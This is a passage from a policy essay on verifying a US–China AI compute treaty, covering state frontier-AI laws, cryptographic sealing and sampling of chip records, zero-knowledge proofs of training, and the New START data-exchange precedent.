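The two American state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these larger companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, while New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). New York's governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

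New York's law makes some developers calculate the relevant figure but doesn't require them to report it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final text, counts the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer close to the threshold therefore has to add up its computing to know whether the law applies. It then gives the state its name, addresses, owners and a contact, but not the total. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which will show the public which companies have crossed 10²⁶ but not by how much.

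New York could ask for more, since the financial regulator that will run the program may consider additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the legislature dropped an early provision that would have made developers hire outside auditors, so the state would have to create the audit step itself. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The law's disclosure section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), sets a fine of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

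No federal law fills the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and training details from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would cover individual training runs but would not produce a count of the country's chips. In a 2026 report, IFP, a Washington think tank, urges Congress to require more openness about automated AI research and risk management, and recommends that export officials track where American chips are sold. These sales records would be more useful for a national total than most of the safety disclosures legislators have focused on.

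The United States came much closer to being able to certify a national total in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the results of safety tests, and the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. Belfield, writing that month, treated the reporting duties as a foundation to build on. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposal. The scheme would have missed every cluster below the threshold, so the government could not have certified a total without much wider reporting.

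Chinese rules focus on the content that AI models provide to the public. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules set no computing threshold and do not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. However, China's industry ministry has for some years announced national figures for computing capacity, with a separate figure for AI. These figures suggest that Beijing could produce a national total sooner than Washington could, although they are not treaty declarations and the United States would want to know how the ministry calculated them.

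Neither the United States nor China has an obvious office to certify its national total. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the talks between the two countries, describes a gap between expertise and authority in both systems. The American body that knows most about advanced models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its arrangements with the leading developers are all voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 added another voluntary process, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Neither the existing arrangements nor the new process gives the center a count of chips. China, according to the briefing, has many agencies with an interest in AI but none clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of advanced models.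 Counting chips requires different skills from testing models, so either government might do better to give the job to officials who already deal with energy or trade.

### When a government is deceived or protects its companies

The most serious objection to certification is that the commission has to trust a government that may have been fooled or may be lying. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's work to elevator inspection. He suggested that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might not be as credible as one from an outside inspector. Their proposal includes an audit by outsiders for much the same reason.

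Deception by a company is easier to deal with than deception by a government. An honest government wants the truth and can search offices, question staff, and set higher penalties for false reporting than New York has. A government that wants to protect its companies has the same powers but will not use them. It might also pressure its own experts. Asia Society says that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days, and that officials reportedly told the center in June to pause publication of its evaluations. Neither episode concerned a treaty, but an office that politicians can silence so easily would not be a convincing certifier.

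Defenders of totals can reply that the other side doesn't have to rely on the certificate, because it has satellites and spies, which are better suited to checking a national total than to checking a list of training runs. Harack and colleagues think that such methods can show the broad outline of another country's investment in computing and power, but give no reliable detail about what its computers are doing. A total mostly describes that broad outline. The invented country's million or so chips would need roughly 1.5 gigawatts, and even a tenth of them would be very difficult to hide at a single site.

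But power use doesn't reveal computing capacity precisely. If an operator replaces 104,000 old chips with new ones that do twice as much work for the same electricity, it adds 104,000 H100-equivalents without changing the building or its power supply. Satellite images would show nothing unusual. The other side would need sales records or an informant to learn which chips were inside. IFP also recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI computing, which suggests that their current monitoring is incomplete.

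Penalties for false certification would help if they were large enough. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a state could lose its certificate and, with it, access to foreign markets for its AI products. Belfield proposes cutting off its supply of advanced chips. Both threats work best against a country that depends on many others, and are much weaker between the United States and China. Each would hurt its own economy by excluding the other, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less to withhold. Either government could still leave the treaty, but it would hesitate to do so over a 5 percent discrepancy in one number.

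## Designs that keep company records at home but let the commission check them

A government already has to collect its companies' records to certify a national total. In a third kind of design, the government keeps those records and sends the commission the certified total and a sealed copy of every record. The commission can't read the sealed copies until the government opens them, and the government can't alter them. The commission can later ask the government to open a few, so that it can compare them with what inspectors find.

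Without seals, a government that learns which data center the inspectors have chosen could rewrite that center's record before they arrive. Sealing locks every record before the inspectors choose, so a government that wants to lie must do so without knowing which records they will examine.

### How to seal a record

Cryptographers call such a seal a commitment. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always give the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find two pieces of data that give the same string.

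Suppose the invented country's government wants to seal the fact that Developer A holds 500,000 H100-equivalents. If it hashed that figure alone, the commission could hash every whole number up to a million, which takes an ordinary computer about a second, and see which one matched. The government avoids this by adding a long random number before hashing:

Seal = Hash(random number, record)

To open the seal, the government hands over the record and the random number, and the commission repeats the calculation. If the result matches the seal, the record is the one the government sealed. The treaty would have to count a refusal to open a seal, or a claim to have lost the random number, as a violation, because otherwise a government could decline to open anything embarrassing.

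One seal over the whole file would force the government to open everything or nothing. A hash tree lets it open one record at a time. The government seals each record separately, hashes the seals in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string, the root, remains. For 200 records, with blanks to fill the tree up to 256, this takes eight rounds. To open one record later, the government supplies that record, its random number and eight neighboring hashes. The commission can recalculate the root from these without learning anything about the other 199 records. The tree also ties each value to its position, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains, so the government can't pass off one data center's record as another's.

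### A sealed declaration for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied these tools to a deadlock over North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of the country's nuclear sites and weapons at the outset. North Korea had good reason to refuse, because the declaration would serve as a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the full declaration at the start but publish only the root, which its diplomats could carry to the talks on a piece of paper.

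The design lays a grid of 151,200 points over the map, roughly a mile apart, and gives each point its own place in the tree. North Korea would probably have 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the entries would be empty, but a sealed empty entry looks just like a sealed full one. The entry for a storage site has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, and the inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer when it acknowledged the site and the inner one shortly before inspectors arrived. Each entry also contains a random number supplied by an outside party, which proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving that number.

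Inspectors would then visit the sites in turn and compare what they found with the opened entries. Each match would make the remaining sealed entries more believable, especially if the inspectors chose the sites at random. North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with places the Americans already knew about. The design allows either approach, and inspections can speed up or slow down with the talks.

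The empty entries let the other side test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects a place, it supplies the coordinates and North Korea shows whether its declaration includes a site there. If the site is declared, both sides wait for a later inspection. If it isn't, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. A country that omits a site at the start can't secretly add it after someone finds it. The parties would need to limit the number of these questions, though, because a government that could ask about all 151,200 points could locate every declared site.

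An AI treaty could use the same kind of grid for data centers. North Korea would eventually open its entire declaration, but a government protecting its developers would want most of their records to stay sealed permanently. The commission would therefore need a way to test those records without reading them.

### Warhead passports

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes one such design. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each warhead has a "passport", and the owner adds an entry whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead. Each entry lists the time, place, status, components, operation and personnel, and includes the hash of the previous entry. The owner sends the other side the sealed entry with a proof that the change obeys the treaty. For example, the proof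 can show that dismantlement took place at a designated facility, or that a journey took a permitted length of time, without naming the facility or the route.

The other side checks the proof at once and stores the seal. At agreed intervals it can pick a sealed entry and ask to see fields such as the location and the operation, while the rest stay hidden. Unless it also asks for the link to the previous entry, it can't tell which entries concern the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are.

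Sometimes an honest country can't produce a proof. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so the journey exceeds the limit. Russia flags the entry as an exception and reveals the explanation. The United States then accepts it or asks a bilateral consultative commission to investigate. A commission on AI could work similarly, leaving routine entries to software and discussing the exceptions.

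Perry and Zhukov built the system, and their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. On a rented cloud machine, a proof took about 33 minutes to generate, after about four minutes of preparation, and about 23 milliseconds to check. Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the system runs an American one and a Russian one side by side, and a forger would have to break both. Using these two functions accounts for much of the delay, because newer ones designed for zero-knowledge proofs need less than a hundredth as many steps. A US–Chinese version could pair the American SHA-256 with SM3, a Chinese national standard, with a similar slowdown.

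Training runs could have passports too, with each quarterly entry carrying a running total and a proof that the total is still within the limit. This would help with a case like Developer C's 300-day run, which passes 10²⁷ FLOP near the end without exceeding about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in any quarter. The first three totals would be about 3.1, 6.2 and 9.3 × 10²⁶. In the fourth quarter the government could not produce a valid proof for an honest entry, and the commission would know that something was wrong without seeing the developer's name or any earlier figures. If the country filed 200 entries a quarter and each took as long as a warhead entry, one machine could generate all the proofs in about five days.

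### Checking the total against sealed entries

The commission also needs to know that the sealed records add up to the certified total. Ordinary hashes are no help with this, because the hash of 500,000 and the hash of 350,000 have no useful relation to the hash of 850,000. A different seal, the Pedersen commitment, makes addition possible:

Seal = remainder of (g^value × h^random number) ÷ p

Here *g*, *h* and *p* are public numbers, and *p* is a very large prime. Multiplying two seals adds their exponents, so the product is a seal on the sum of the two values.

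To illustrate the method with small numbers, let *g* be 2, *h* be 3 and *p* be 47, and count chips in units of 50,000 H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Units (secret) | Random number (secret) | Sealed entry (sent to the commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **20** | **19** | |

The government announces the two sums, 20 and 19, but not the figures behind them. The commission multiplies the sealed entries, 36 × 25 × 32 × 3 = 86,400, divides by 47 and gets a remainder of 14. It then calculates 2²⁰ × 3¹⁹, divides that by 47 and again gets a remainder of 14. The entries therefore add up to 20 units, or 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and the commission still doesn't know how many each developer has.

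With numbers this small, anyone could cheat by trial and error. A real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent based on elliptic curves. The parties would also have to choose *g* and *h* together by a public procedure, because a government that knew which power of one equals the other could open the same seal to a different figure.

Even then, a government could cheat with a negative number. Suppose its country has 1,200,000 H100-equivalents. The government could invent a fifth company, seal an entry of minus 200,000 for it, and certify a total of 1,000,000, which would match the sum of the sealed entries.

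A range proof prevents this by showing that a sealed number lies between two limits. The government writes the number in binary, seals each digit separately, and proves that each one is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. The commission combines the sealed digits according to their place values and checks that the result matches the original seal. With 20 digits, the number must lie between 0 and 1,048,575, so a negative entry fails.

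The same method works for a cap. Suppose no company may hold more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. The government gives one range proof for the company's sealed figure and another for 600,000 minus that figure. The commission itself can calculate the seal on the difference. If the proofs show that neither number is negative, the company is within the cap, and the commission doesn't learn whether it holds 599,000 or 5,000.

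A government could also attach such proofs to the size of every training run. This weakens one of the main arguments for giving the commission company records, that the commission can't tell from a total whether any single run broke a limit. For the quarter with one run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and sixteen of 10²⁶, a government that had recorded the runs honestly couldn't produce a valid proof that every run was under 10²⁷. But if the government recorded the large run as two runs of 7.5 × 10²⁶, both entries would be under the limit and the total would still be right.

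### Opening records at random

The commission can look for false entries by choosing some at random and asking the government to open them. If there are *N* records, *k* of them are false and the commission opens *n*, its chance of opening at least one false record is:

1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* records from *N*, and C(N − k, n) is the number of ways to choose only true ones. With 200 records, 4 of them false and 40 opened, the chance of opening at least one false record is about 59 percent. It would be 20 percent with one false record and about 90 percent with ten.

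A government might accept a 41 percent chance of escaping detection for an important secret, at least once. If it filed four false records every quarter, its chance of escaping detection for a whole year would fall to about 3 percent. But by then the commission would have read 160 company records, which is a lot for a scheme meant to keep them private. A 95 percent chance of detection in a single quarter would reduce privacy further, because the commission would have to open 105 of the 200 records.

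More detailed records make sampling work better. If each record covers one data center for one day, forty centers produce 3,600 records in a 90-day quarter. The hidden run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs about half the country's chips all quarter, so if the centers are of similar size, the government has to falsify about half the records. If the commission opened ten at random, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding a false one. A treaty with a much lower limit is harder to check. An illegal run that fits in one center for 30 days requires only 30 false records, and the commission would have to open 360 to have a 96 percent chance of finding one.

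The required sample stops growing once the number of records is very large. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that if 0.1 percent of a data center's traffic records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching the misreporting, however much traffic there was.

The draw has to be random and happen after the sealing. Neither government would let the other pick the numbers, but they can pick them jointly. Each seals a random number, then both open their seals and add the two numbers. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

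### What to compare an opened record with

The 59 percent is the chance of opening a false record, but the commission can recognize the record as false only if it has other evidence to compare it with. If a record lists 25,000 chips serving customers at one data center on 3 March, the commission needs a meter reading from that day, a count of the chips on the floor, or a log of network traffic. The government must not be able to alter that evidence either, so the instruments have to be in place before the period begins.

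The fingerprinting design shows how hard it is to build an instrument that both sides trust. Its devices sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. They send hashes of the traffic to the other side, which can later pick some and require the operator to produce the matching data. A passive splitter on the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the other side, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. The two sides never have to trust the same processor. The devices also rewrite parts of the traffic where an operator might hide a message, and they even out its timing, since a pattern of short delays can carry information too.

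These precautions make it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret run, but they don't directly prevent the run. The design also relies on inspectors having checked the building for other connections, and it isn't meant to find hidden data centers.

The other calculations would miss hidden sites too. A secret data center has no record, so its chips are missing from the total, no range proof covers it and no random draw can select it. Commitments and proofs show that the sealed entries agree with one another and with the declared total, but not that the entries are true or that none are missing. The grid that Philippe and colleagues designed helps with omissions, but only if somebody already suspects the right location. If the government also sealed an entry for each chip's serial number, the commission could check the entries against manufacturers' sales records as a national regulator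 would, but like the regulator it would miss unrecorded chips.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that their system depends on accurate national databases. They think nuclear powers have strong reasons to keep accurate records, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and a second, fake set of books might not match what foreign intelligence sees. The argument is weaker for AI chips. Cloud providers need honest accounts of who used which chips because they bill customers by the hour, but a company that trains a model on its own chips has no customer to bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud providers' billing and operating records as usable for monitoring now, but notes that they don't cover developers' own data centers or add up work across providers.

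Opening records also weakens the secrecy that the seals were meant to protect. One remedy is to have a computer check the records instead of a person. Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard. The inspected side controls what leaves the building, and the other side makes sure that nobody has tampered with the machines. The cluster takes in the records and supporting evidence, and perhaps outputs only "pass" or "fail". Forty such answers contain at most 40 bits, far too few to leak a model or a customer list. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data center, with simple verification devices at the sites it would check.

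### What works in 2026

A commentary in Lawfare presents private computation as a way for the United States and China to verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Most of the cryptography needed for a ledger of chip counts and run sizes already exists. Hash trees are routine, and the warhead prototype handled rules more complicated than adding four numbers. Proving mathematically that a training run happened as its record describes is much harder.

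Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), of Shenzhen University, report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If large training runs had the same ratio, proving one step in every thousand would double the computing a developer needed. Proving a step is difficult partly because the proof must account for every intermediate number. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the model a layer at a time. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

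Proofs that a model gave a particular answer are improving faster. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates them as still needing research because of the computation they require for the largest models, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. But Xia and colleagues also list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. Such a system would help a commission check that chips declared as serving customers were doing so, though it wouldn't prove anything about training.

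Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think the obstacle is that most systems first translate a model's arithmetic into a different kind of number. Their design would instead prove the calculations the chips actually performed, using a training plan sealed in advance, observations of network traffic and seals made during the run. They estimate that a usable demonstration would slow training by less than 10 percent and is about 36 months away, which means mid-2029, if someone solves the 13 open problems they list.

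Checking samples takes less work than proving everything. The design in *Training Witnesses* (2026) keeps a sealed transcript of every training step, and checkers occasionally challenge steps. Cankaya also prefers to check random samples, for now on isolated machines, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

Another option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that keeps data encrypted while an approved program examines it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. They report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024. They also expect that states could get around most technical checks until much more research is done, and they consider interviews and whistleblower programs the options closest to ready.

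Instruments are at a similar stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools a treaty most needs, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. External devices could arrive sooner. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a system that records network traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools on H100 servers. Lucid's testers publish their failures as well as their successes, and these results will be more informative than another untested design.

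Chinese researchers are working on the same problems and have reached similar views of how far the work has progressed. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data, but that verifiable safety remains at an early stage. Dong thinks the tools can be built before political trust exists, and wants China and the United States to design them jointly. Joint design matters in practice because neither government is likely to accept the other's sensors in its data centers without helping to design them.

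Shih and colleagues, whose paper for the Safe AI Forum appeared on 24 November, likewise discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. They say public authorities and companies will need to be involved in finding workable arrangements. A sealed ledger requires their involvement early, because officials have to agree on what a record contains and companies have to keep the underlying evidence for as long as someone may ask for it.

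Even before the research is finished, governments could seal their records from the treaty's first day, prove the sums and caps, and open a sample for comparison with power meters and chip counts. If developers also sealed and kept copies of their models and logs from each run, the commission could check them years later with better tests than exist now.

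## What the United States and Russia exchanged under New START

Under New START, the U.S. and Russian governments did all the filing, and they gave each other far more detail than national totals. Twice a year they exchanged a database that identified individual missiles and bombers, and inspectors traveled to bases to check it. The treaty can look like a precedent for certified national totals because it limited three totals for each country, each government answered for its own, and those totals were the only official figures most people ever saw.

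Under Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, signed in 2010, neither country could have more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, or 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not in use, from February 2018. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons. An accurate total is enough to show whether a country is within limits like these, or within a cap on its chips. The negotiators wanted itemized data anyway, because an American inspector who knew only that Russia had 1,549 warheads couldn't tell which base to visit or what ought to be there.

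The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each but contained no data exchange or inspections of its own. These were unnecessary because the first START treaty, signed in 1991, provided both until it expired in December 2009. New START then replaced the Moscow Treaty and included its own verification system.

### From one government to another

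The United States and Russia exchanged the database every March and September. It listed how many missiles, launchers and bombers each country kept at each base, their types and technical characteristics, and figures for the warheads they carried. The two governments also shared coordinates and diagrams of the sites.

Under New START, every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, including missiles in silos and on submarines. START had required one only for missiles built for mobile launchers. The US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, which reproduces the START rules, defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number that the owner applies with its own technology.

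Between database exchanges, the governments notified each other of changes. START had already required a notice within five days of each change in the data, giving the type of weapon, its location and the date, according to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*. New START kept the five-day rule and also required 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

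Together, the notices and databases made a simple set of accounts for each base:

Missiles in September = missiles in March + arrivals − departures

If a base had 27 missiles in March, and notices recorded four arriving and two leaving, the September database should have shown 29. If it showed 28, the other government could ask about the missing missile by its number. With only a national total, that government might not have noticed the discrepancy, since a mistake at one base could cancel out a mistake at another.

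The two governments exchanged the data through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in Russia's defense ministry. The data did not pass through the treaty's commission, and the treaty did not require the companies that built the missiles to file anything.

### What inspectors could check

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors checked the number and type of weapons and the warheads on them. The other eight were for places such as storage depots, repair facilities and test ranges, and for sites a government had declared closed.

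At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end with a cover over each warhead, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. The hosts had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. A sealed ledger of data center records works on the same principle, except that New START needed no cryptography because the hosts could hand over the numbers.

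Ten such checks a year could deter large lies but not small ones. If Russia had understated the warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors chose missiles at random, ten checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false number (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only 1 percent of the missiles had false numbers, the chance would have been less than 10 percent. To detect smaller lies, the United States had to rely on the accounts for each base and on satellites.

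### Three totals for the public

The public received a much shorter document. These are the totals for 1 September 2011, seven months after the treaty took effect:

| | United States | Russia | Limit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 822 | 516 | 700 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,790 | 1,566 | 1,550 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 1,043 | 871 | 800 |

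In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, called the six numbers in the first release "slim picking". They were the totals for 5 February 2011, the day the treaty took effect. He could work out the number of American bombers, because the total of 882 deployed missiles and bombers included 450 land-based missiles and 288 on submarines, which left 144. He had no reliable breakdown for Russia. He knew that the country was retiring several old types of missile, but he couldn't tell from the total which ones had gone.

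In the September figures, Russia had five fewer deployed missiles and bombers than in February but 29 more warheads. It might have put more warheads on existing missiles, or replaced old missiles with new ones that carried more. Readers of the public totals could not tell which, but the American government could compare two databases and several months of notices.

New START's warhead total also depended on a counting rule that treated each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. According to Kristensen, fewer than half of the 144 American bombers in the February count had nuclear missions, and the bases held perhaps 300 bomber weapons, none of them loaded on aircraft. Nobody could recalculate the total under a different rule without the separate figures behind it, and the same is true of a total in H100-equivalents.

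The public saw so little because Article VII of the treaty limited what each government could publish. Both could publish the three totals for either side. Each could also publish data about its own forces, but needed the other government's agreement in the commission to publish anything more about that government's forces. Neither could publish coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams without such an agreement. The United States later released breakdowns of its own forces by type and base, but Russia did not.

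Outsiders had seen much more under START. The two governments exchanged a memorandum of understanding, a long document with data on each type of weapon and each facility. Kristensen's *New START Data Exchange* recounts that the governments routinely released only aggregate numbers, reportedly because Russia objected to publishing the unclassified memorandum, but the United States would give a copy to anyone who asked. An American official told Kristensen that all the New START exchanges, however, were classified. One reason may be that New START's database recorded how many warheads the missiles actually carried, which is more sensitive than the fixed number START assigned to each type of missile.

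The United States and Russia exchanged more than totals under New START, though outsiders who judged the treaty by its fact sheets could easily have thought otherwise. In 2023, when the United States had stopped sending its data to Russia, it still published its own three totals, which the US State Department (2023) described as "a small portion" of the data it was withholding.

### The commission and a dispute over 101 launchers

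Article XII created the Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which American and Russian delegations met privately, normally twice a year. The commission discussed compliance, new kinds of weapon, and which data the governments could make public. It also settled practical details, such as how each side would demonstrate its equipment for recording or playing back telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight (*Agreement Number 1*, 2012).

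Disputes about data were harder to settle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), both countries met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, and the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia objected that the real number was 101 higher. The United States had stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers after converting them so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, but Russia said it couldn't confirm that the conversions were irreversible. Russia also objected that the United States had excluded four missile silos by calling them training silos.

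The delegations argued about this for years without resolving it, but they knew what they disagreed about. Russia could name the types of weapon, give the number of each, and explain why it thought they should count. If the United States had sent only the number 800, Russia could have rejected it but would have struggled to show where the extra 101 came from. The episode also suggests that detailed data don't prevent political arguments in a commission. The United States had hidden nothing here, and the two sides still disagreed about what the treaty required it to count.

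### Inspectors at the factory gate

Companies own most AI chips, so New START's treatment of missile manufacturers is more relevant to an AI treaty than its treatment of air bases. Two earlier treaties went further.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its memorandum listed factories, including plants run by General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. Ordinary inspection teams could not enter missile factories, but each country could keep inspectors continuously outside one plant in the other country for 13 years. Soviet inspectors, and later Russian ones, watched the gates of a plant at Magna, Utah, where a private company, Hercules, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, where a Soviet state factory assembled a permitted missile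 that resembled a banned one.

These inspectors checked what left the plant. They could examine vehicles and containers large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty, and at Votkinsk they had a large X-ray machine to look inside missile canisters. They had no right to walk through the workshops or read the company's designs. Hercules therefore kept its production methods confidential even though foreign officials were at its gate for years.

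START continued this arrangement for factories that made missiles for mobile launchers. It kept the Americans at Votkinsk and allowed similar monitoring of a Utah plant owned by another private company, Thiokol. Each side could also inspect certain other named plants to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there.

New START ended permanent monitoring at missile factories. The parties still declared their production facilities, and the treaty counted a new missile from the moment it first left one, but the 18 yearly inspections did not cover these sites. The 48-hour warning and the identifiers partly replaced the inspectors at the factory gate. If a missile turned up at a base with a number that had never appeared in a notice, the other side would know that something had gone wrong.

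Governments have declared private plants by name and let a rival's inspectors stand outside them. This is a precedent for applying a treaty to companies, but a narrow one. Hercules and Thiokol made weapons for the US government, which could require their cooperation by contract. The government would need a new law to require the same of an AI developer that sells to the public. Also, no government asked a missile manufacturer for anything comparable to training code.

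Most advanced AI chips are made at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Neither the United States nor China could open those plants to the other's inspectors on its own authority, so under an agreement between them, the two countries would need Taiwan's cooperation to start counting chips at the factory, which would be a natural place to begin. Otherwise, they would have to start further down the supply chain.

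### How the exchange ended

New START's inspections stopped before its data exchange did. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, as relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, which had last met in October 2021. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation of the treaty over the inspections and the missed meeting, but did not accuse it of exceeding the treaty's limits.

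Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation. Russian officials promised to stay within the numerical limits, but Russia stopped sending the database and the notices. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid" and argued that Russia remained bound by the treaty. In response, the United States withheld its own database in March and, from 1 June, its notices, telemetry and access to its bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Both countries continued to announce missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement.

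For its last three years, the treaty still had limits, but the two countries exchanged almost no data. The United States had to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise mainly from satellites and other intelligence. The State Department concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2023 but might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Without the database, American intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

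The detailed exchange broke down first, while Russia still promised to respect the totals. The United States could not fully check that promise, so its survival does little to show that totals are good evidence. Supporters of totals could fairly reply that a detailed exchange requires steady cooperation, which a government can withdraw quickly.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Donald Trump wanted a "modernized" treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

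Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that the two countries had reached an understanding in Abu Dhabi to observe the treaty's terms for at least six months, without putting it into legal form. According to Liang, a Russian spokesman confirmed that the sides had discussed the idea, but American officials did not confirm this. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not in talks on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

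Most recently, Trump and Putin met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The statement includes no limits or data exchange. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin described the statement as unambitious.

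### How far the comparison with AI goes

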